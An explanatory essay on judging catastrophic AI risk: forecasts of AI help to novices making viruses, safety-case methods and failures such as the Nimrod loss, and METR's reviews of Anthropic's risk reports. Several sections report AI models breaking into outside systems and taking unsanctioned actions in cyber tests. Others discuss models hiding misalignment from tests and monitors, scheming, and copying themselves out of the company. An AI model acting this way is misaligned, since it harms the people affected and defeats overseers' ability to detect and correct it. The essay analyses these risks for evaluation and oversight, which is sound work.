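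The specialists also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Two such estimates are more useful for a decision than a single probability, because the difference between them is an estimate of what the measures would achieve. But the lower figure assumes both measures, so a developer can't tell how much its own safeguards would contribute.

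A laboratory trial soon provided evidence about the link. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were in, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reported how they did:

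| Novices who would complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, or about 21 novices, but only about five succeeded in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the median forecaster expected.

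The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In 2025 people expected AI to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and in the later study they overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. An organizer therefore can't correct the experts' forecasts by moving them all up or down. Together, the results suggest that experts overestimated how much a high test score means in practice, which counts against the 1.5% figure. But the trial tested beginners using models that newer ones have since surpassed, and it provides little evidence about how much AI can help a trained biologist.

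Parry and colleagues also did something close to Cooke's test. They ranked the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. In the first survey, these 15 gave a median probability of 0.18% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. The middle half of the top group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a more than seventyfold spread. Accuracy on these questions did little to settle how likely an outbreak is, and nobody knows whether 0.18% is closer to the truth than 0.3%.

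Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. The evidence may explain some of this convergence, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, and people often move toward the middle when they see what others think.

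The forecasters also said how the results of future trials would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They didn't expect that result soon, and predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A new trial could check the 2026 prediction within months, and one in 2030 could check the other. Neither could check the 0.7% risk estimate, but a regulator would know before either trial began which result should cause alarm.

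## How does a safety case justify a conclusion?

A developer that wants to release a model has to explain why test results, attack models and expert forecasts together mean that the model is safe enough, because this evidence alone doesn't settle the decision. In a safety case, the developer writes this explanation as an argument, in enough detail for a critic to identify any step that fails.

British regulators adopted safety cases after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). In the 1970s, a government committee had also concluded that detailed safety rules were not working (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Companies followed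 the rules without thinking, and many rules were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. Safety cases instead required each company to find its own hazards and argue that it had controlled them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The top of the tree is a broad claim, such as that an aircraft is safe for a certain kind of mission. Narrower claims below it are meant to establish it, and the branches end in evidence, such as test results or expert opinions. Arguments explain why each level supports the one above.

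*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, an engineer might argue that an aircraft is safe because each of its hazards is under control. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with one that is easier to test. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't break into real networks because it can't solve hacking puzzles.

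Decomposition assumes that the list of hazards is complete, and substitution assumes that the puzzles are a good guide to real networks. The developer should write these assumptions into the tree and support them with evidence where possible, because they are often the easiest part for critics to attack.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the tree. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a valve never sticks, and cites test results as evidence. A record of a stuck valve would rebut the claim, and a faulty gauge in the tests would undermine the evidence. If the engineers had tested a different type of valve, that would undercut the argument, because their results could be accurate and still not support the claim.

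### An example: can the model help a novice?

In the example below, a developer claims that its new model cannot give novices meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. The example follows the structure that Goemans and colleagues propose, but the details and figures are invented.

The developer first has to define the terms in the claim. A serious attack is one that cuts off electricity or water to at least 100,000 people for a day. A novice is someone who is comfortable with computers but has no security training. The model gives meaningful help if it brings a novice up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

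The developer then lists the ways a novice might get into a utility's systems, chooses a test for each one, and counts how many tasks a typical participant completes:

| Route | Test | Novice alone | Novice with the model | Apprentice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit an unknown software flaw | 40 hacking puzzles | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Exploit a known flaw that the utility hasn't fixed | 40 copies of flawed programs | 5 | 8 | 17 |
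| Plant malicious software through a supplier | 20 tasks on a sealed network | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Novices with the model do worse than apprentices on every test, so the developer concludes that the claim is true. This conclusion depends heavily on the definition of meaningful help, because the model doubled the novices' scores on two of the tests. If there are far more novices than apprentices, even this much help could lead to more attacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their approach considers how skilled attackers become but not how many attacks they make.

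Suppose an outside reviewer finds that the novices used the model only through an ordinary chat window, although a free program lets the same model run code, check the errors and try again. This is weak elicitation, meaning the testers did not bring out everything the model can do. The finding undercuts the argument, because the scores in the table are still accurate but no longer support a conclusion about the model's abilities. The developer then repeats the first test with the free program, and the typical novice solves 13 puzzles, two more than the apprentice, which rebuts the claim.

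Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training they give a model until further work yields little. They would require less effort when the attackers are unskilled. That seems risky, since an unskilled attacker can download a tool that a skilled one made. They also suggest setting the pass mark well below the dangerous level, which leaves room for improvements that the testers didn't find.

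The reviewer also points out that a novice could use the model to write a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The developer never tested this route. The omission seems serious, because the largest relative increase in damage that SaferAI predicted with its models came from amateurs who used AI to write fraudulent emails.

An omitted route is usually harder to deal with than weak elicitation. The developer can repeat a weak test with better tools, but testing the email route wouldn't show that the list of routes is complete. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest routes first, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. They still say uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

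The developer in the example would have to abandon the claim that its model is unable to help. It could argue instead that its safeguards prevent the model from helping, or that the model could help but reliably refuses. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-6 Astra. The model was too good at hacking for OpenAI to argue that it was unable to help, so OpenAI had to base its judgment on its safeguards.

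### How confident should the developer be?

The top claim in a safety case is usually a flat statement, such as that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Suppose the argument for it has ten premises, all of them necessary, and the developer is 95% sure of each one. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A developer who is confident in every premise should therefore be only 60% confident in the whole argument. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, it would have to be about 99.5% confident in each premise.

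If a single mistake would make all ten premises false, the joint confidence could be as high as 95%. If no two premises could be false at the same time, it would be 50%, because the ten 5% doubts would add up. The developer can therefore use 50% as a lower bound without knowing how the premises are related.

If a premise is false, the developer has failed to show that the model is safe, but the model may still do no harm. A joint confidence of 60% in the premises therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance of disaster.

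In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such a figure for part of the case that Goemans and colleagues had outlined. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds the argument so that each step follows logically from its premises, then searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether they are small enough to accept. An argument is assigned a probability only after it has passed these checks.

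Barrett and colleagues chose the part of the case that deals with new kinds of cyberattack. A developer can't test for an attack that nobody has invented, so the template relies on the developer to notice such attacks after release and shut the model down. In Barrett and colleagues' more specific version, the developer detects a new attack within one day, revises its safety case within five, and takes the model offline within one more.

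Each of these three claims needs evidence, along with an assumption that the evidence can be relied on. A seventh premise is that the company goes from each step to the next without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave the seven elements made-up probabilities between 60% and 90% and multiplied them:

(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound on overall confidence is zero. To raise it to 95%, the company would have to be about 99.3% sure of every element. It is hard to see how anyone could be so sure that executives would take a profitable product offline within a day. These seven elements are also only a small part of the full case.

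Barrett and colleagues also tried to obtain better-grounded probabilities from a panel of 50 experts played by a language model. They asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the original template was to hold. Seven received estimates between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model might hide its abilities even when testers trained it to reveal them, received 19%.

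The panel gave similar answers when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, which shows only that the language model was consistent. The model had also done well on 100 questions from a forecasting site, but those questions had known answers, whereas nobody has a record of how often AI companies follow their own shutdown plans.

The numbers were hard to defend, but producing them improved the argument. Barrett and colleagues calculated that answering the doubt about whether the company would notice an attack in time would raise the overall figure from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about the executives would raise it only to 20%. This suggests that the company should work on detection first. As with a fault tree, such a ranking can be useful even if the total is badly wrong.

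The exercise also revealed a problem that better numbers wouldn't fix. If the company might miss some new attacks, Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the danger they pose. But the company was relying on detection because nobody can foresee those attacks.

Multiplying probabilities also lowers the calculated confidence when a developer adds an assumption it had previously left unstated, even though the addition makes the argument more transparent. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts raise the figure by hand to compensate, which makes cases harder to compare. A better remedy is to support the same claim with two separate arguments. If they are independent and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. However, an AI model that hides its abilities could invalidate both arguments.

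Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that nine could give implausible results. For most of the methods, the only evidence of reliability was a worked example. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of such calculations and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the figures mainly to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

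### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance plane of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The plane exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for it only a year or two earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the plane. The people who worked on the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the task became a matter of filling in forms. He found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified".

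The 30 years were much weaker evidence of safety than people thought, because conditions had changed. The Nimrods were getting older and harder to maintain, and the air force was using them more heavily. They also had a history of fuel leaks, which should have counted against the claim that they were safe.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although the fatal hazard was among those nobody had dealt with properly. A clearer diagram would probably not have helped much, because anyone who read the list of open hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished. The people responsible already believed the conclusion and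 had little reason to read the list closely.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he calls the "thud factor". He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

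### Guarding against confirmation bias

The Nimrod's safety case is an extreme example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases encourage this bias. She reasons that a safety case is by definition an argument for why a system is safe, so an engineer who has to write one begins with the conclusion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject some objections to them, such as the belief that companies write them only when development is over, but they accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible.

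AI developers could easily make this mistake. A team that expects its model to be bad at hacking may choose puzzles that are too hard for it, and then treat the low scores as confirmation. Someone who wanted to show that the model was dangerous would try easier puzzles, better tools and other approaches.

Hawkins would build in this kind of opposition from the start, by having the team look for evidence against the claims at each level of the tree before adding the next. The team then treats the top claim as a proposal to test. If the team waits until the tree is complete, a serious objection may mean redoing months of work, and the team will be under more pressure to explain it away.

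The team should also record its doubts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to one way of drawing these diagrams, says that engineers may rely on assumptions early in a project but should replace them with evidence as it goes on. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the diagram should show where the problem is and what needs fixing. The Ministry also has guidance on what to do if the conclusion of a safety case is that a system is not safe enough. An AI developer needs equivalent guidance, because a review can't do much good if the system will be released whatever the result.

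Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of challenge: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, in which the defense and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. In one example they describe, outside reviewers of a missile defense system discovered that it might launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

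Outside testing of an AI model can lack the safeguards of a trial. A prosecutor can demand documents and has time to prepare, while an outside tester usually sees only what the developer agrees to show and may have only a few days, as Apollo Research did with Astra. A judge who works for neither side decides a trial, but the developer decides whether the tester's objections matter. The two sides' biases are therefore unlikely to cancel out.

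### Do AI safety cases follow established practice?

In 2024, several groups of researchers proposed that AI developers should write safety cases. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into types, including inability, safeguards and trustworthiness. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched what an early case might look like, without claiming it would be sufficient or sound. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research program, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. Much of their appeal came from their long history in nuclear power and aviation.

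*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly propose to test a finished model and then argue that it is safe to release. Engineers justify the safety of an aircraft engine by explaining which design decisions make a failure unlikely, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of that explanation. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers who leave out such an explanation can't cite the record of safety cases in aviation as a reason to trust their own.

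This criticism is largely right, though AI developers would find it hard to copy aircraft engineers completely. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but nobody can yet explain how a particular training decision affects everything a model does. Developers could still record the decisions they do understand. For example, a company that kept detailed hacking material out of its training data would have a reason to expect low scores on hacking tests before running them. Low scores would then be more convincing, because weak elicitation would no longer be the most obvious explanation.

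Feakins and colleagues also criticize how the template by Goemans and colleagues supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The template places evidence about monitoring and emergency plans directly beneath this claim, with no argument to connect the two. It is not obvious how such evidence could show that there is no risk. At best it could show that the company would limit the damage. Barrett and colleagues had tried to supply the missing argument with their seven-day plan, and writing it out made its weaknesses easy to see.

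### Can companies produce a strong enough case?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are a good use of researchers' time. He thinks that people who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason less well about it, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence about the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting such evidence throughout development. That describes good practice fairly, but good practice can't be assumed, since the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience.

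Greenblatt also doubts that companies could make a strong enough case for the most dangerous systems. By strong enough, he means that the total risk of an existential catastrophe from one company's AI would stay below about 0.25%. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he puts its chance of making such a case at less than 20%. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments and rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Even with unusually favorable evidence, Greenblatt expects he would still put the chance of scheming at about 3%, so the company would need further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk about twelvefold.

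These figures are Greenblatt's own judgment and face the same objections as other estimates of extinction risk, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on them. A company that stopped work until it could make a strong safety case might fall years behind its competitors, so he expects it to carry on without one. If so, tests designed for a safety case are of little use unless a bad result would also persuade people outside the company that there is a danger.

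Events in 2026 provide some evidence that companies will slow down for safety. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But a safety case is supposed to make a company stop before there is an incident, which is harder when competitors are close behind and nobody has been harmed.

Cotra has a different reason for thinking that safety cases are premature, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that there is too little evidence for outside groups to check safety cases and verify companies' promises to slow down, as people in the industry want them to do. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. She therefore wants companies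 and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone concentrates on verification. The investigators would think of ways a model might be dangerous and then find out whether it is.

She expects publication to let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they can't easily do now because rivals have social and legal reasons not to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Publication would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators, since anyone could compare their conclusions with their evidence. Her employer, METR, carries out such investigations, so she has an interest in the proposal, but it would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

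Investigators who follow her advice are more likely than the developer to notice an omitted route, because they don't start from the developer's list. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and even a large collection of published findings won't settle that without an argument that connects them. In the cyberattack example, a company could have published the table of scores as evidence, but the reviewer could see that the chat window mattered only after reading an explicit claim about what the scores meant.

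Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Evidence about cyberattacks is harder to publish than most, because a novice could learn how to break into a utility from a full account of how testers got a model to do it.

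## Did Anthropic's risk ratings survive outside review?

Anthropic publishes reports that rate catastrophic risks and give much of the argument for the ratings. METR, where Cotra works, has reviewed several of these reports. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would, acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February with ratings for four kinds of risk, and Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

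### A survey of 16 employees

One of the four risks was that AI would automate research and development. Anthropic worried that very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could use new technology against people. It found the probabilities hard to assess, and its staff did not agree on a figure. Even so, it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as "very low", because the model could not yet fully automate the work of researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it did not test separately whether the model could automate research on energy or robotics.

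Anthropic could no longer show through testing that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model scored close to the maximum on most of the AI research tasks in one internal set. It scored 0.613 on another set, whose designer had judged that only a score below 0.6 would rule out a match for such a researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been steady. The rating therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

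Anthropic asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and had too little information about the organization to set priorities.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the answers were less uniform than that. Five of the 16 people at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after the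 follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have ticked it. Even if all 16 had chosen it without any follow-up, the average of their estimates could have been anything from zero to just under 50%. A larger survey with the same answers would not have narrowed that range. Anthropic's case was that the model lacked the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Replacing one is a long way from causing a catastrophe, so even a 40% chance of it might go with a small risk of disaster, but Anthropic had not estimated the steps in between.

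The follow-up could also move the result in only one direction. If six employees misread the question, and three rated the model too high while three rated it too low, checking only the worrying answers would correct the overestimates and leave the underestimates. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

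METR also objected that two parts of the survey could each have nudged employees toward reassuring answers. The introduction stated that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and the table with the most important question had a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' work had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately, and nobody had tested the 16 employees' calibration on questions with known answers.

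Better survey results would still have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic had not explained why AI would automate AI research before it automated other research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it. If researchers spend one day in five deciding what to study, and AI does the other four days' work in almost no time, research could go up to five times as fast with people still in charge.

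METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there was no credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had Anthropic's report to go on.

METR's agreement is good evidence that the rating was correct, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's method was sound, because nobody had months of public use to look back on when the company published its report in February. A developer that repeated the method with a more dangerous model could get the same 15 answers and be wrong. METR suggested remedies that would take little effort. It wanted an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a blank space for any percentage, along with more participants and neutral wording. It also recommended tracking measures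 that might give earlier warning, such as how much Anthropic spends on different research inputs.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is far more detailed. It covers the company's models as of July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

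The argument is structured as a safety case, with eight numbered claims beneath the conclusion. Anthropic divides the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models into parts. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as an AI that deliberately does poor safety research, hides flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copies itself out of the company. It argues separately that little of the risk comes from unlisted routes or from people who deliberately corrupt a model.

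Anthropic then sorts the remaining misalignment by whether it already knows about it, and by whether it is pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is roughly a product of three terms:

chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nobody stopped it × chance that nobody stops it

Anthropic gives most of the terms a value in words:

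| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some contexts | Low, as a joint rating with harm | Low, as a joint rating with chance | Low |

The table shows what the conclusion depends on. For known misalignment, Anthropic has already observed models misbehaving, so it relies on the harm being small. For severe and pervasive misalignment, it offers no reassurance about the harm and has only modest confidence in its ability to step in, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the "very low" chance that such misalignment exists.

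But verbal ratings can't be multiplied. Suppose "very low" means anything from 0.01% to 1%, and "somewhat low" anything from 5% to 30%. Their product would be between 0.0005% and 0.3%, a 600-fold range that doesn't yet include uncertainty about the harm. Anthropic could have given ranges like these and let readers do the calculation. The ranges would still have been judgments, but critics could have seen which ones mattered.

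It is also hard to see how Anthropic arrived at "very low" for severe and pervasive misalignment. It gives four arguments. Two of them, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests, suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its review of how it trained the new ones, suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are reasonably independent.

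For example, suppose an "unlikely" argument would move someone from 50% to 20%, and a "somewhat unlikely" one would move them from 50% to 35%. If all four arguments were independent, together they would lower the probability to about 2%. If the arguments from earlier models and from alignment tests were the same evidence counted twice, the result would be about 7%. Those two arguments do share an important assumption, that Anthropic would have noticed if the models had been severely misaligned.

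### When is finding nothing reassuring?

Anthropic defends this assumption in the first of its eight claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It defines these as the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to evaluate and control them. Much of the case depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly treats a lack of evidence of a problem as evidence that none exists.

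Finding no evidence of a problem is a good reason to doubt it exists if a search would probably have found it. In the spring, METR took the lack of reports about Opus 4.6 automating research as a sign that the model couldn't do it. Many people were using the model, and anyone who had automated a field of science would have had good reason to talk about it. The inference may be weaker for misalignment, because a misaligned model may have a reason to hide the problem and, if it is capable enough, may succeed.

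An invented example shows how much the ability to hide misalignment matters. Of 10,000 models, 1,000 are severely misaligned, and 50 of those can hide it completely. Anthropic's tests catch 90% of the other 950, or 855 models. The remaining 9,145 models have a clean record, but 145 of them are misaligned, including 95 that the tests missed by chance and the 50 that hid. A model with a clean record therefore has a 1.6% chance of being misaligned, down from 10% before the tests. If 300 of the 1,000 could hide, the chance would be 3.9%. If all of them could, it would stay at 10%, because a clean record would be no evidence of alignment.

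Misaligned models that can hide are also more likely to pass the test. They make up one in 20 of the misaligned models tested, but more than one in three of those that pass. This affects the last factor in Anthropic's multiplication, the chance that nobody stops the harm. Suppose that monitoring after release stops 90% of the harm from ordinary misaligned models and none from those that can hide. About 60 of the 9,145 models would then do unchecked harm, or 0.65%. An analyst who multiplied the 1.6% by a 10% chance of monitoring failing would get 0.16%, a quarter of the correct figure. Multiplying gives too low a result because covert capabilities defeat both the tests and the monitoring, so the two failures are not independent.

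To support the claim about covert capabilities, a developer needs more evidence than the fact that it has never caught a model hiding something. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unreliable on complex tasks and had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, which would make an elaborate deception difficult. A developer can also train a model to misbehave and test whether colleagues can detect the misbehavior without being told what it is. This gives an estimate of how often the search works, at least for the kinds of misbehavior that someone thought to plant.

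Anthropic's own searches have missed incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search through roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents of its models breaking into other organizations' systems. The search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering material for METR, and then found a fourth incident. That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know about it when it rated the model's risks in February.

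Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the incident is not strong evidence that the model was misaligned. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed some of them, but the model had not concealed anything. This is a more ordinary failure than deception by an AI, but it does just as much to weaken an argument that relies on a search having found nothing.

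Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the original search, and finding the known incidents was a sensible check, but four incidents are too few to measure reliably how many the search misses. A search that misses a fifth of all such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, and one that misses half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic's search also looked for signs of internet access, which are easier to define than signs of a hidden goal.

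Other evidence gives reason for caution. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the August report, highlights an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, and training that put pressure on models' written reasoning. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out what a monitor would need to see.

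Anthropic concedes much of this. Its list of limitations says that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. Any of these, if true, would undermine its most important claim. Listing them helps the reader but does not resolve them, and the rating stands only if Anthropic is right that they are unlikely.

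### Agreement for a different reason

In October, METR published its review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

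So METR accepted the "low" rating without accepting most of the argument for it, as it had done with the "very low" rating in the spring. If Anthropic had shown that its safeguards worked, some of that evidence might carry over to a more capable successor, but an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as models become more capable.

The evidence about those limits was fairly thin. In June, before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tried the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR said it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone. It also saw the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, concentrate on the wrong measures of success. With a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that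 Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment about research is reasonable, but a less capable model might still do serious harm.

More evidence about known misalignment has also emerged. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task. Anthropic had not yet examined the records of those tests when it published its rating. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

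The rate of nine in 43 (21%) is not a reliable guide to ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The runs also provide little evidence of covert capabilities, because investigators could find the misbehavior in the records. They are more relevant to Anthropic's claim that known misalignment does little harm, which the company made before studying one of the most serious examples.

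### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

METR returned to the question of automated research in November, after Anthropic had revised its threshold. The new threshold applied if AI doubled the pace of progress from its level before AI assistance. This deals with METR's earlier complaint that research could accelerate dangerously before AI automated all of it, but it requires someone to measure the pace.

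Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

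No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was misleading about the uncertainty, even though it reported the estimate accurately. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

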